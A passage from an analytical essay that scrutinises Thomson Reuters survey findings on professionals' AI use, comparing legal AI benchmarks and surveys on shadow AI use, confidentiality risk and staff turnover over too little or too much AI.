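Thomson Reuters asked people who saw such a mismatch what had caused it. The percentages add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one cause. The numbers of people below are rough upper estimates based on the strategy figures discussed after the table.

| Reason | Share of people who saw a mismatch | People | Share of all 1,816 |
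|---|---|---|---|
| The right tools are not in place | 47% | 250 | 14% |
| People lack the training to work in the intended way | 43% | 230 | 12% |
| The strategy has not led to clear priorities | 32% | 170 | 9% |
| There is no shared understanding of the strategy | 30% | 160 | 9% |

The size of this group depends on the 35% who reported a strategy-execution gap and the 17% of all professionals who say their organisation has no strategic direction on AI. The company's own writers have combined these figures incorrectly. Runyon adds them as if they were shares of the same total and concludes that "more than half" of professionals are affected.

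But the 35% applies only to people whose organisation has a strategy, and they can make up at most 83% of the sample. Thirty-five percent of 83% is 29% of the whole sample, and adding the 17% with no strategy gives 46%. In another article, Thomson Reuters puts the mismatch at "almost one-third" and the share without a strategy at 18%, then calls the total "roughly half", which is about right. The true total would be lower than 46% if some respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a strategy. This was common in law firms, where one in four professionals either did not know their firm's strategic ambition for AI or thought it had none, according to Thomson Reuters.

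The corrected total is much smaller than the 91% who reported a value gap. At least 45% of all respondents, about half of those with a gap, reported one without saying that their organisation lacked a strategy or failed to follow one. Better strategy may well help, and people at organisations with a strategy were far more likely to say AI was meeting expectations. But the four reasons explain why strategies stall, and Thomson Reuters asked less than a third of its sample about that. It has not published a similar list for everyone who thinks AI could do more.

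Thomson Reuters also concludes from the four reasons that the barriers are "not primarily technical". The answers on training, priorities and shared understanding support this. The most common answer, missing tools, fits less well, since an organisation can explain its plans clearly and still not buy the software. The published answers leave out an important possibility, that people had the right tools but found the output unreliable. Outsiders can't tell whether the survey offered that answer, or how many respondents would have chosen it.

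It may have been popular. In the separate *2026 AI in Professional Services Report*, Thomson Reuters found that reliability and accuracy were the leading reasons professionals hesitated to use generative AI in their work. Their hesitation doesn't prove that the tools failed, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the technology was ready and only the organisation lagged. A lawyer who doubts an answer has to check it, and in the contract example checking took two of the eight hours that the tool had saved.

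### Few organisations measure the return

Employers could settle much of this argument by measuring what AI does for them, but only 18% of professionals in the *AI in Professional Services* survey knew that theirs did. Many others were unsure, so the true share of organisations that measure could be well above 18%. Still, most people using the tools have no results to consult. Bad Faith notes that employers who do measure mainly track cost savings, usage and staff satisfaction. Few track client satisfaction or new business won.

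The same survey suggests that AI use has grown faster than the work itself has changed. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of professionals whose organisation uses generative AI rose from 22% to 40%, while the share who called it central to their organisation's workflow rose from 13% to 16%. Both editions show a wide gap between using AI and relying on it, though the figures probably overstate how common AI is because Thomson Reuters screened respondents for familiarity with it.

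Without measurements, respondents had to judge the value gap by comparing what their organisation gets from AI with what they think it could get, which depends on how capable they believe AI is. If AI models improve faster than a firm's use of them, its staff may report a larger gap even though the firm gets more from AI than it did a year earlier. Some respondents may also have compared their employer's results with claims in advertisements. The survey can show widespread disappointment with the use of AI, but not that AI yields little.

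Thomson Reuters has begun to sell help with this problem. In August 2026 it partnered with Laurel, whose AI software analyses how people spend their working time, to help law firms find out whether their technology is paying off (Robbie, 2026, *Thomson Reuters and Laurel target law firms' AI ROI challenge*). Good time records would at least show whether the six hours in the contract example went to another client or were lost.

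### Profits from new legal work

Law firms' high profits in 2025 are weak evidence of whether AI was working. Average profits at large and midsize American firms rose 13% that year, and the firms billed 1.9% more hours than in 2024. In January 2026, Thomson Reuters attributed most of this growth to tariffs, regulatory upheaval and record rate increases, and forecast that demand would shrink by mid-2026.

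A later report, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Rates Report 2027*, gives AI a larger role. It finds that AI is now raising law firm profits, mainly by creating new demand for legal work and less by making firms more efficient. It also describes client demand as strong, so the predicted slump seems not to have arrived. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI brings professional firms little. However, the report agrees with the software research that the expected efficiency gains have been slower to show up in firms' accounts.

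AI has probably created new demand for legal work by making legal letters easier to write. In-house lawyers quoted in Legal Futures' *Growth in AI-generated legal correspondence “not about to level off”* (2026) expect the boom in AI-written correspondence to continue. A customer can produce a detailed complaint in minutes, and a company may then pay a lawyer for hours to answer it. The law firm's profit rises, but its client is worse off than if the letter had never come. An associate who answers such letters all week might see only a heavier workload, and say in a survey that the firm was getting too little from AI.

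New demand may not last either, because clients have the same tools. Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* that companies increasingly use AI and their own legal teams for work they once sent out. The manufacturer in the contract example could stop asking its law firm to review supply agreements. It would save the full $6,000 in fees, less the cost of its own lawyers' time, and the firm would lose the work even if its associate had learned to do it efficiently.

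## Missing tools and unapproved AI use

Missing tools were the most common explanation professionals gave for stalled AI strategies. This could mean that an employer had bought nothing, or that it had bought software staff didn't trust with client work. Almost all of Thomson Reuters' respondents wanted AI to protect confidential data (96%), draw on authoritative content (94%) and give reasoning they could explain and defend (90%).

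These demands come from the way the professions work. Lawyers and accountants owe their clients confidentiality, so they need to know who can read what they type and how long the provider keeps it. Authoritative content means statutes, court decisions and tax rulings that a judge or tax inspector would accept. Specialist tools usually supply it through retrieval, in which the software searches a database and passes the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The reasoning matters because a professional has to sign the work, and 47% of respondents said the individual professional is ultimately responsible for errors in AI-assisted work.

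An employer can learn little from these nearly unanimous answers, since few accountants would say in a survey that leaking client data is acceptable. A more useful question would have been how much speed or convenience people would give up for these protections.

### Who lacks the tools

Of the professionals who use AI at work, 41% said they don't have tools that meet these conditions. In corporate functions the figure is 59%, although Thomson Reuters doesn't make clear whether that figure is also limited to people who use AI.

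The main report also describes the missing tools more narrowly, as tools "specifically designed for professional work" and built on verified content. Suppose an accounting firm pays for a business version of ChatGPT under a contract that keeps client data private, and connects it to the tax code. Its staff might have everything they asked for and still count as lacking professional-grade AI, because nobody designed the product for accountants. Thomson Reuters treats "enterprise-level" tools as a separate category, so some of the 41% probably have secure general-purpose software.

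| Group | Lack professional-grade AI | Use AI their employer hasn't approved |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 41% (of those who use AI at work) | 34% |
| Corporate functions | 59% | 36% |
| Law firms | not stated | 34% |
| People who say their organisation is too slow on AI | not stated | 41% |

### Why people use unapproved tools

Suppose the associate reviewing the manufacturer's supply agreement has no approved AI tool, or one that can't handle a document that long. The review is due in the morning, and the first pass would take minutes with a personal chatbot account. The firm's approval process might take months. If the associate uses the chatbot and checks the result, the partner sees a good review delivered on time and has no reason to ask how it was done.

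Thomson Reuters argues that employees turn to shadow AI when their organisations move slowly. Its figures offer some support, since 41% of respondents who say their organisation is too slow use unapproved tools, compared with 34% overall. But many people who have no complaint about the pace must use them too. If half of all respondents thought their organisation too slow, which is only a guess, 27% of the other half would still use unapproved tools.

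The corporate figures are harder to explain if missing tools are the main cause of unapproved use. If the percentages in the table covered everyone in each group, 59% of corporate staff and about 36% of everyone else would lack professional-grade AI. Yet unapproved use would be 36% among corporate staff and 33% among everyone else, a difference well within sampling error. Corporate security software may block many chatbots, which would hide part of the shortage's effect. Convenience and curiosity, which Thomson Reuters also lists as possible motives, may also matter more than the shortage.

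The survey also groups very different acts together. A tax adviser who asks a chatbot to shorten a routine email and one who uploads a client's accounts could both report using unapproved AI. An employer would want to know how many of its staff upload client information, but Thomson Reuters has not published a figure for this. Buying an approved tool also can't fully solve the problem, because some people with access to professional-grade AI don't use it.

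### What can go wrong

If the associate pastes the supply agreement into a personal account, the manufacturer's prices and terms end up on the servers of a company that has no contract with the law firm. Depending on the account's settings, the provider may store the text or use it to train later models. The firm can't ask the provider to delete the text because it doesn't know the text is there. The associate may have broken a confidentiality promise even if nobody outside the provider reads the text.

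Lawyers also have to worry about legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep certain communications with a lawyer out of an opponent's hands. Privilege generally depends on confidentiality, so sharing a communication with an outsider can end it. Whether a chatbot provider counts as an outsider may depend on the country and the service's terms. A business contract that forbids the provider from reading or reusing the text puts the firm in a better position than a consumer account does. If privilege is lost, the other side in a lawsuit may be able to read the client's candid account of what went wrong.

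A leak of this kind may never be discovered. Invented citations are easier to catch because lawyers file them in court, where opponents and judges look them up. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) report more than 400 court cases worldwide involving citations or statutes fabricated by AI. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that court filings by prominent law firms contained made-up material as recently as April 2026.

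According to Afane and colleagues, most of the reported incidents involved consumer chatbots and few involved commercial legal research platforms. This only slightly supports the case for approved tools, because far more people use consumer chatbots. Nobody knows how many filings each kind of tool has helped to write, so we can't calculate an error rate for either.

An invented case is also the easiest error to find. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation to a real case can still be unsound, because the case may come from the wrong jurisdiction, be out of date or fail to support the point. Alexander, who is responsible for the reliability of CoCounsel at Thomson Reuters, makes a similar argument in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026). He considers misattributed authority potentially more dangerous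 than a fabricated case, because it looks right until somebody reads the passage.

Specialist tools make these mistakes too. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) describes an early test in which Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, gave false or unsupported information in 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI in 33% and GPT-4 in 43%. All three products have since changed or been overtaken, but the test is a reason not to treat employer approval as proof of accuracy.

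### Are general tools good enough?

Hasker writes in the foreword that general-purpose AI tools "are not sufficient for fiduciary-grade work". This is nearly true by definition, because Thomson Reuters defines "fiduciary-grade" by features it builds into its own products. Outsiders could, however, test whether specialist tools give better legal or tax answers than general ones.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct independent comparison, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. The company put 200 questions about American law to three specialist research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to practising lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) gives the scores for each criterion. The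 bottom row of the table below applies Vals AI's weights to those scores.

| Criterion | Weight | Specialist tools | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Quality of sources | 40% | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Ready to share with a client | 10% | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| Weighted total | | 77% | 75% | 69% |

Nearly all of the specialist tools' small lead came from their sources. ChatGPT was just as accurate overall, and more accurate on five of the ten types of question. It even had better sources on questions that depended on the latest guidance, because it could search the open web while the specialist tools often searched only their own databases.

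Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the biggest sellers were absent. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well specialist tools perform as a group. CoCounsel did appear in an earlier Vals AI test, in February 2025, but that test included no general model. According to Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, CoCounsel scored between 73.2% and 89.6% on four tasks, including summarising documents, and beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on each.

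Afane and colleagues at Stanford tested legal AI tools against a general language model, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states and an answer key compiled by government attorneys. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI survey tool was right 58% of the time and the LexisNexis equivalent 64%. The general model, though older, scored higher with ordinary retrieval, at 66% by one figure in the paper and 70% by another. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

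Westlaw's tool came close to doing that. When asked which states offer an alternative way to calculate a claimant's eligibility, it listed 49, while the government's list had 38. Its query box accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other systems. The missing background probably lowered the tool's score, although a lawyer using the product would face the same limit.

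The researchers' own specialist tool, STARA, scored 83%. They raised this to 92% after finding that many of its apparent errors were correct answers missing from the government's list. They did not recheck every answer from the commercial tools, but in a sample of three questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct. STARA's result shows that specialist design can help a great deal, but a buyer can't assume that a product has that design just because the vendor sells it to lawyers.

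*Legal Research Bench* (2026), a harder test by Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI, gave 13 newer general models 413 research questions written by practising attorneys. An answer passed only if it included every required point, about nine per question, and its citations checked out. With search tools, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, compared with 8.7% from memory alone.

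The pass rate looks low partly because the standard is strict. A model that met each of nine requirements 85% of the time, with random misses, would meet all nine on only 23% of questions (0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23). Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 85% of the available credit but passed more than 23% of questions because its misses were concentrated in the harder ones. The strict standard still makes sense for lawyers, who can't tell in advance which part of an answer is missing. In many failed answers, a central legal conclusion was wrong or absent.

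These results support part of the Thomson Reuters argument. Authoritative content matters a great deal, and a lawyer who uses a chatbot without search tools for legal research is taking a serious risk. But the models in this test used ordinary web search and CourtListener, a public database of court opinions, rather than Westlaw. These tools raised the 13 models' pass rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

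General models are also improving quickly. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the best pass rate on Legal Research Bench rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October. On a test from the legal AI company Harvey, in which a system works through a whole client matter, the share of matters completed without missing any criteria rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. These matters have a median of 57 criteria, according to *Parthenon Law* (2026), so a system that handles most of the work well will still usually miss something.

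Thomson Reuters compared its own language model with general models in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026). The company made the model, also called Thomson, by further training Qwen3.5, a general model whose weights anyone can download. On the legal tests, Thomson averaged 78.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 78.3%. On tax, Thomson scored 85.1%, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 86.3% and Kimi K3, another general model, at 86.7%. The extra training improved on Qwen3.5's scores of 73.3% on law and 81.9% on tax, and brought the model roughly level with the best general models in the comparison.

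Vals AI also ran Thomson on Legal Research Bench, where it earned 73% of the available credit in a single attempt and 79% when it merged three attempts into one answer. Seven of the 13 general models scored above 79% with one attempt each. The comparison is rough, because the runs may have covered different parts of the question set, and Thomson presumably had to use the test's search tools instead of the company's databases.

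Thomson did better with those databases. In a comparison on 2,009 legal tasks, 35 attorney editors preferred its answers to those of five OpenAI and Anthropic systems in 54% to 64% of cases, and preferred the rival's in 26% to 33%. The rivals had web search but no legal databases. Thomson Reuters uses the title "attorney editor" for the staff who maintain Westlaw, so the judges may have worked for the company, but they did not know which system had written which answer.

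Their detailed ratings put Thomson's answers ahead by 5 to 10 points out of 100 on completeness and by 6 to 9 on usefulness. On legal soundness, Thomson ranged from 2.4 points ahead to 1.2 points behind. Chen and colleagues conclude that its advantage did not come mainly from being correct more often. More complete and useful answers are a good reason to pay for legal databases, but they don't show that general tools fall below a standard of accuracy that specialist tools meet.

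According to Alexander, attorneys in the company's tests of CoCounsel preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks, and it took under eight minutes to finish assignments that would take a lawyer about six hours. Those results are impressive, but they don't show how CoCounsel compares with a general model, because he gives no score for one on the same tasks.

There is still little independent evidence on legal AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the few existing studies measure different things, and that each covers particular tools at one point in time. There is even less evidence for tax and accounting, and the tax scores above come from the company selling the product. A firm choosing software in late 2026 would probably learn more by giving two tools the same 30 questions from its own files. It would still need to read the contract to check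 confidentiality, because none of these accuracy tests covers what a provider does with client data.

### Would people refuse a job without the tools?

Thomson Reuters also presents professional-grade AI as a way to attract staff. It found that 62% of professionals would take access to such tools into account when considering a new role. Among people who already use them, 32% would turn down a role that didn't offer them, compared with 12% of people without access. At law firms, 24% of all professionals would turn down such a role.

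The company's explanation is that professionals see what the tools can do and then "won't work without" them, but its own figures show that more than two-thirds of users would work without them. The 20-point gap between users and people without access could exist even if using the tools had never changed anyone's mind.

Suppose, as an invented example, that professionals are either AI enthusiasts, 40% of whom would refuse a job without good AI tools, or everyone else, 5% of whom would. These shares stay the same whatever tools people have now. Enthusiasts tend to join firms that have the tools, or nag their employers into buying them, so they make up 77% of users but only 20% of people without access. The survey would then find the following:

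- Users who would refuse: 0.77 × 40% + 0.23 × 5% ≈ 32%
- People without access who would refuse: 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 5% = 12%

These match the published figures exactly, yet giving everyone the tools would not produce any more refusals. Sorting probably doesn't happen on that scale, and some people surely come to depend on software they use every day. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) reports a LexisNexis survey in Britain in which 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they were completely dependent on AI to do their jobs. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the survey can't show how much each contributes.

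The comparison also leaves out people who have the tools but don't use them, about 18% of those with access. They are presumably less attached to the tools than users are. If 12% of them would refuse a job without the tools, the figure for everyone with access would be about 28%. That is the fairer number to compare with the 12%, because some employees will ignore the software their employer buys.

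A better test would give the tools to a random half of a firm's staff, as Microsoft did with Copilot, and ask everyone about job offers six months later. The answers would still be hypothetical. People can turn down an imaginary job without consequence, but with a real offer they would also have to consider the salary, the commute and the manager. A lawyer who dislikes the new firm's software might still take the job for an extra $40,000 a year.

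## Why AI at work makes some people want to leave

Thomson Reuters starts its explanation of why people want to leave with those who use AI most. Suppose a tax manager uses AI every day and learns what it can do long before the partners who set the budget. The manager asks for better tools and waits months for an answer, while a friend at another firm already has them. Eventually, the manager decides it would be easier to find a new employer than to get the firm to change.

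The closest outside support comes from LexisNexis, a competitor of Thomson Reuters. Artificial Lawyer's *'Give Us Legal AI Or We're Leaving'* (2025) reports that 11% of LexisNexis' 887 respondents in the UK and Ireland said a failure to embrace AI could lead them to consider leaving, rising to 19% at larger firms. Today's Wills and Probate gives the latest figure as 22% of lawyers, up from 16% a year earlier. Some of that rise may come from differences in the samples and the wording. In LexisNexis' *Two-thirds of UK Lawyers Now Use AI, Yet Firm Culture Slows Progress*, also from 2025, the question was about a failure to invest adequately in AI, and the figures were 18% in private practice and 19% in-house, both above the 16%.

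The share of lawyers who think their career would suffer if their organisation failed to embrace AI rose from 28% to 46% in a year. Only 22% would consider leaving, so at least half of those who expect that harm would apparently stay.

According to *The AI hiring myth* (Warren, 2026), the lawyers in the Thomson Reuters survey most likely to leave over inadequate tools are senior ones with the authority to buy AI. People who know the products well are understandably hard to satisfy. But these lawyers help decide what their firms buy, so they are an odd example of staff held back by their employers. They are also the people that companies selling legal AI, including Thomson Reuters, most need to persuade.

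Keen AI users may be more likely to leave because they have more job offers. EY (2025), the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 15,000 employees in 29 countries and found that those with the most AI training were 55% more likely to leave, which it attributed to opportunities elsewhere. Morse (2025) reports in *AI-savvy workers know they have the upper hand in the labor struggle* that Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, found that 78% of top performers who use AI were actively looking for a new job, while 65% of people who resist AI planned to stay. But this compares top performers, whom other employers want whether or not they use AI, with resisters of every ability.

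Heavy AI use isn't generally associated with unhappiness at work. ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, found from more than 30,000 American responses that daily or near-daily AI users reported the highest engagement, motivation and commitment. Its worldwide data classed 30% of daily users as fully engaged, compared with 14% of those who never use AI. AI may not be the cause, since engaged people may be quicker to try new tools. The tax manager could still be typical of heavy users at slow employers, but most heavy users don't seem to be in that position.

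### Three directions for AI

The three possible futures in the Thomson Reuters survey are directions an organisation could take with AI. The earlier contract review, in which AI cut an associate's work from ten hours to four, shows how they differ. Under Elevate, the associate would spend the six hours saved advising the manufacturer on how to negotiate. Under Scale, the associate would start on the next agreement and finish two and a half reviews in the time one used to take. Under Reimagine, the firm might stop selling single reviews and offer to monitor all the manufacturer's contracts for a yearly subscription.

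| Direction | Share who prefer it | Use AI several times a day | View of their organisation's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevate | 52% | not stated | More likely than other groups to call it about right |
| Scale | 31% | 51% | More likely than average to call it too slow |
| Reimagine | 7% | 61% | 55% call it too slow |

Another 8% chose none of the three. One Thomson Reuters article says the 7% describe Reimagine as their "current reality", but LawNext reports that 7% would prefer that direction.

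Each direction has a drawback. Elevate may drive away clients who mainly want a low price, and the advantage of Scale shrinks as competitors speed up too. Reimagine needs years of investment before it brings a return, and some staff may not adapt to the new roles. A professional could reasonably prefer any of the three, and half the sample prefers the one that keeps human expertise at the centre.

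The table supports part of the company's account, since the people who want the most change use AI the most and are the least patient. But only one in five Reimagine supporters is considering a move, so it is harder to explain why Thomson Reuters calls them the most mobile.

If "most mobile" means most likely to leave, and all these figures cover the same people, then no more than 20% of Elevate and Scale supporters can be considering leaving either. The three groups make up 90% of the sample, so they would account for at most 18 of the 22 percentage points that the headline figure represents across all respondents. The other 4 points would have to come from the remaining 10% of the sample, about 40% of whom would be considering leaving. Most of that 10% wanted none of the three AI futures, so the people most likely to leave would be those least attracted by the company's vision. Thomson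 Reuters more likely based the figures on different groups of respondents, or used "mobile" to mean able to find another job.

### People at odds with their employer's direction

The survey asked people which direction best described their organisation and which they preferred. Those whose answers differed were "almost twice as likely" to be considering leaving within 12 months.

The report's two figures for the size of this group, 35% and "nearly half", could both be correct. If 17% of respondents work somewhere with no direction and 8% of the rest prefer none of the three, the two answers can be compared for only about 76% of the sample. Thirty-five percent of the whole sample would be 46% of those people. This is a guess, which Thomson Reuters could confirm or refute by publishing the counts.

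If "almost twice" means 1.9 times, the 215 people considering leaving within a year would include roughly 17% of mismatched people and 9% of the others with a mismatched share of 35%, or 16% and 8% with a share of 48%. If disagreement about direction caused the whole difference, getting everyone to agree would reduce the 215 by about 50 to 65 people, or 24% to 30%, and the rest would still be considering leaving.

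The comparison also combines people with opposite complaints. An accountant who wants Reimagine at a firm that chose Elevate thinks the firm is too timid. Another who wants Elevate at a firm that chose Scale may think it uses AI to push more work through with less care. Thomson Reuters counts both as mismatched. Even if every Reimagine supporter disagreed with their employer, they would account for only 7 of the 35 percentage points, so at least four in five mismatched people want something less radical than Reimagine. Some presumably want their employer to move faster, but others may want it to slow down.

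### Too much AI, or AI on somebody else's terms

In October 2026 the job site ZipRecruiter reported that 25.1% of workers planned to leave over how their employer views or uses AI. This is close to the Thomson Reuters figure, but it may include both people who want less AI and people who want more. According to Tilo (2026), in *AI makes work more enjoyable*, 30.5% of workers in the same report wanted less AI in their next job and 20.4% wanted more. Nobody has published that breakdown for the people planning to leave, but if they were divided in the same proportion, about 15% of all workers would be leaving for less AI and 10% for more. ZipRecruiter suggests reasons ranging from employers who don't use AI to worries about ethics and privacy. More than half of the respondents said AI had made their work more enjoyable.

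Some people object mainly to being forced to use AI. Click Boarding's *(A)I quit! The retention risk of getting AI adoption wrong* (2026) cites a survey of 4,000 people in which 22% said they would be likely to leave a job because of "excessive AI use". Click Boarding, which sells software for bringing new staff into a company, does not name the survey. Its own research consisted of search data, employee reviews and social media posts. Human Resources Director's *Is your AI strategy driving employees away?* describes the same 22% as workers who would consider leaving if forced to use AI in ways they did not support. That is a different grievance, because a person might think their company uses too much AI in customer service without having to use any themselves.

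The share of workers who might leave was much smaller in a survey that asked a more specific question. Resume Now, which makes an AI résumé builder, asked more than 1,000 American workers how they would feel if their employer required them to use AI every day. According to Trade and Industry Development's *59% of Workers Expect Employers to Use AI to Cut Jobs* (2026), 9% said they would feel very negative and consider leaving, 20% would feel somewhat negative, 38% neutral and 33% positive. The 9% may be a little low, because no answer suited people who would feel only mildly annoyed but would still look for another job.

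Others say AI has made the job itself worse. UKG, which sells workforce-management software, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed about 7,400 frontline employees in ten countries, a group that includes people who serve customers in shops or care for patients. *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI* (Blake, 2026) reports that 58% of the Gen Z workers (those now in their teens and twenties) at companies using AI planned to leave because it had made their work worse. Gen Z was eight points more negative than all frontline staff on two other questions, so the share of all ages planning to leave is probably lower. Frontline staff also do very different work from lawyers and accountants. But 49% of the frontline workers who use AI said it had added to their workload and burnout, which could happen in an office too.

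Too much AI can wear out the keen users Thomson Reuters describes. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and researchers at the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about "AI brain fry", the mental fatigue that comes from using or supervising too many AI tools. Of those who reported it, 34% intended to leave, compared with 25% of the others, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that early adopters and enthusiasts were most at risk. When an enthusiast leaves, the employer might not be able to tell whether the reason was months of checking the work of several AI agents or a wish for better tools.

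The BCG study includes the comparison group missing from the Thomson Reuters report, and it found a modest difference. The share intending to leave was 9 points higher among AI users with brain fry than among those without it, with a margin of error of about 7 points because only 14% of AI users, at most about 208 people, reported brain fry. Even if brain fry caused the whole difference, ending brain fry would reduce the share intending to leave only from about 26% to 25%, because most people who wanted to leave did not have it.

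### Fear of losing the work

Changing employers does little for someone who thinks AI will make their profession unnecessary. A survey published in June 2026 by Adaptavist, a workplace software consultancy, found that 33% of 2,500 knowledge workers in the UK, the US, Canada, Germany and Spain were considering changing industry because of AI. Salivio (2026), in *One in three workers eye industry exit over AI fears*, describes the 33% in one passage as "actively looking" to move, which is stronger than considering it.

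More than half of respondents (54%) thought AI would reduce the need for their role within five years, and 34% said it had made them think about retiring early. Adaptavist reports that 25% of workers are exploring professions less exposed to AI. Salivio's article describes them as 25% of the people considering a move, which would be only 8% of the sample.

Dislike of AI doesn't explain these answers well. Adaptavist's *Tackling the AI-driven ‘white-collar exodus’* reports that 67% of the same workers want their organisation to use more AI. Yet *Many workers would remove generative AI, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 38% would remove generative AI tools from the world altogether. The two shares total 105%, so at least 5% of respondents gave both answers. They may think generative AI is bad for workers but that an employer without it will fall behind. Top executives, few of whom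 can have had AI forced on them by a manager, were more likely than the average worker to be considering a change of industry, at 46%.

In reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor, however, people in leadership roles wrote about AI most positively and insurance claims adjusters were strongly negative, according to an analysis described in *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026). Merchant argues that attitudes to AI at work depend mainly on power. The UKG survey gives some support to that view, since 59% of frontline staff said their employer had never asked how AI was affecting them, while 91% of executives thought it was making frontline jobs easier.

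Employers may struggle to tell from employees' behavior whether they are resisting AI or are enthusiastic about it. Writer, a company that sells AI agents, and Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 knowledge workers and executives and found that 29% of employees admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) lists both refusing to use AI and using unapproved AI tools among the acts of sabotage. Thomson Reuters interprets the use of unapproved tools as a sign that staff want to move faster. Of those who admitted sabotage, 30% said they feared losing their job to AI and 26% blamed a poorly executed AI strategy.

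The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. It predicts that half of the enterprises without a comprehensive AI strategy for their people will lose their top AI talent by 2027. This forecast is about companies, and the announcement doesn't include the percentage of workers who want to leave. It also doesn't include a definition of "top AI talent", so a large bank that lost its three best AI engineers might count. Gartner found that 88% of employees with company AI tools also use personal ones for work, which it links to a risk of losing important staff.

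| Sponsor | Sample | What the answer refers to | Result | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Professionals with a value gap, from a survey of 1,816 | Considering leaving within two years | 24% | Too little value from AI |
| LexisNexis | Lawyers | Would consider leaving an organisation that failed to embrace AI | 22% | Too little AI |
| ZipRecruiter | Workers | Planning to leave over how the employer views or uses AI | 25.1% | Either |
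| Unnamed, cited by Click Boarding | 4,000 people | Likely to leave over "excessive AI use" | 22% | Too much AI |
| Resume Now | More than 1,000 US workers | Would feel very negative about compulsory daily use and consider leaving | 9% | Compulsion |
| UKG and Workplace Intelligence | Gen Z staff, from about 7,400 frontline employees | Planning to leave because AI made work worse | 58% | Worse work |
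| BCG | 1,488 US workers | Intending to leave, with and without brain fry | 34% and 25% | Strain |
| Adaptavist | 2,500 knowledge workers | Considering a change of industry because of AI | 33% | Mostly fear for the job |
| Gartner | 12,004 employees and managers | No published figure on leaving | none | none |

Almost all the sponsors sell software, advice or job advertisements to employers, who have more reason to buy if they think their staff may leave.

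### How a complaint becomes a plan

Turnover researchers have long held that dissatisfaction only partly explains why people quit. James March and Herbert Simon argued in *Organizations* (1958) that people leave when they want to move and moving looks easy. In the 1990s Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell added that many departures begin with a sudden event, such as a missed promotion or a call from a recruiter, that makes someone reconsider a job they had been putting up with.

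A tax manager might complain about the firm's software for years before finding a reason to leave. That reason could come when the firm signs a three-year contract for the same software and, a week later, a recruiter calls from a competitor with better tools. For an employee who dislikes AI, the reason may be criticism from a manager. Click Boarding describes one social media post, which it did not verify, in which an employee reported getting their first poor performance review for not using AI.

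Many unhappy employees stay because they don't think they can leave. In a 2026 survey by the consulting and insurance firm Marsh, one in four employees were unsatisfied but didn't believe leaving was an option, while 12% planned to leave within six months, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Gaps in leadership are driving workforce risk* (2026).

Stated plans can also change quickly. In January 2025, 51% of American workers said they would quit over a compulsory return to the office. By December only 7% said so, HR Dive reports. A weaker job market is a more likely explanation than a change in how people feel about commuting, though the surveys may also have differed in wording or in whom they reached. ZipRecruiter likewise attributes low turnover in 2026 largely to the market and says workers are already planning their next move. Thomson Reuters' 24%, measured in March and April 2026, may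 therefore depend partly on how easily respondents thought they could find another job.

Workers' alternatives also depend on their complaint. The tax manager needs only one employer with better tools, and more firms buy them every year. Someone who wants to avoid AI has fewer places to go as adoption spreads. A translator or claims adjuster who expects AI to replace the whole occupation gains little by moving to a competitor, which may be why Adaptavist's respondents talked about changing industry or retiring. Among equally unhappy workers, those keen to use AI are probably the most likely to start applying for jobs.

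### Similar percentages from opposite complaints

The 24% who may leave over too little value from AI and the 22% who may leave over too much AI can't be added together to mean nearly half of all workers, because the surveys covered different people and one person could say yes to both questions. For example, a lawyer might leave a firm that refused to buy a good research tool, and might also leave one that made everybody use a bad chatbot.

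The 24% also can't show that too little AI is a more important complaint than too much. If Thomson Reuters asked about leaving because AI had failed to deliver the expected value, as its conditional wording suggests, a lawyer who wanted to leave because the firm used too much AI couldn't say so. LexisNexis asked lawyers about a failure to embrace AI, which also leaves out the opposite complaint. ZipRecruiter's question covered both, and its respondents leaned towards less AI, but they came from many occupations, and professionals who use AI every day may well lean the other way.

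The results may be similar partly because people who already want to leave agree with whatever reason a question offers. A survey could test this by randomly dividing lawyers into three groups and asking one whether they would consider leaving over too little AI, another over too much AI and the third over an uncomfortable office. If about 20% of each group said yes, the figures would mostly reflect general restlessness. If 24% of the first group said yes and only 8% of each of the others did, Thomson Reuters would have good evidence that professionals' main complaint about AI is that they get too little from it.

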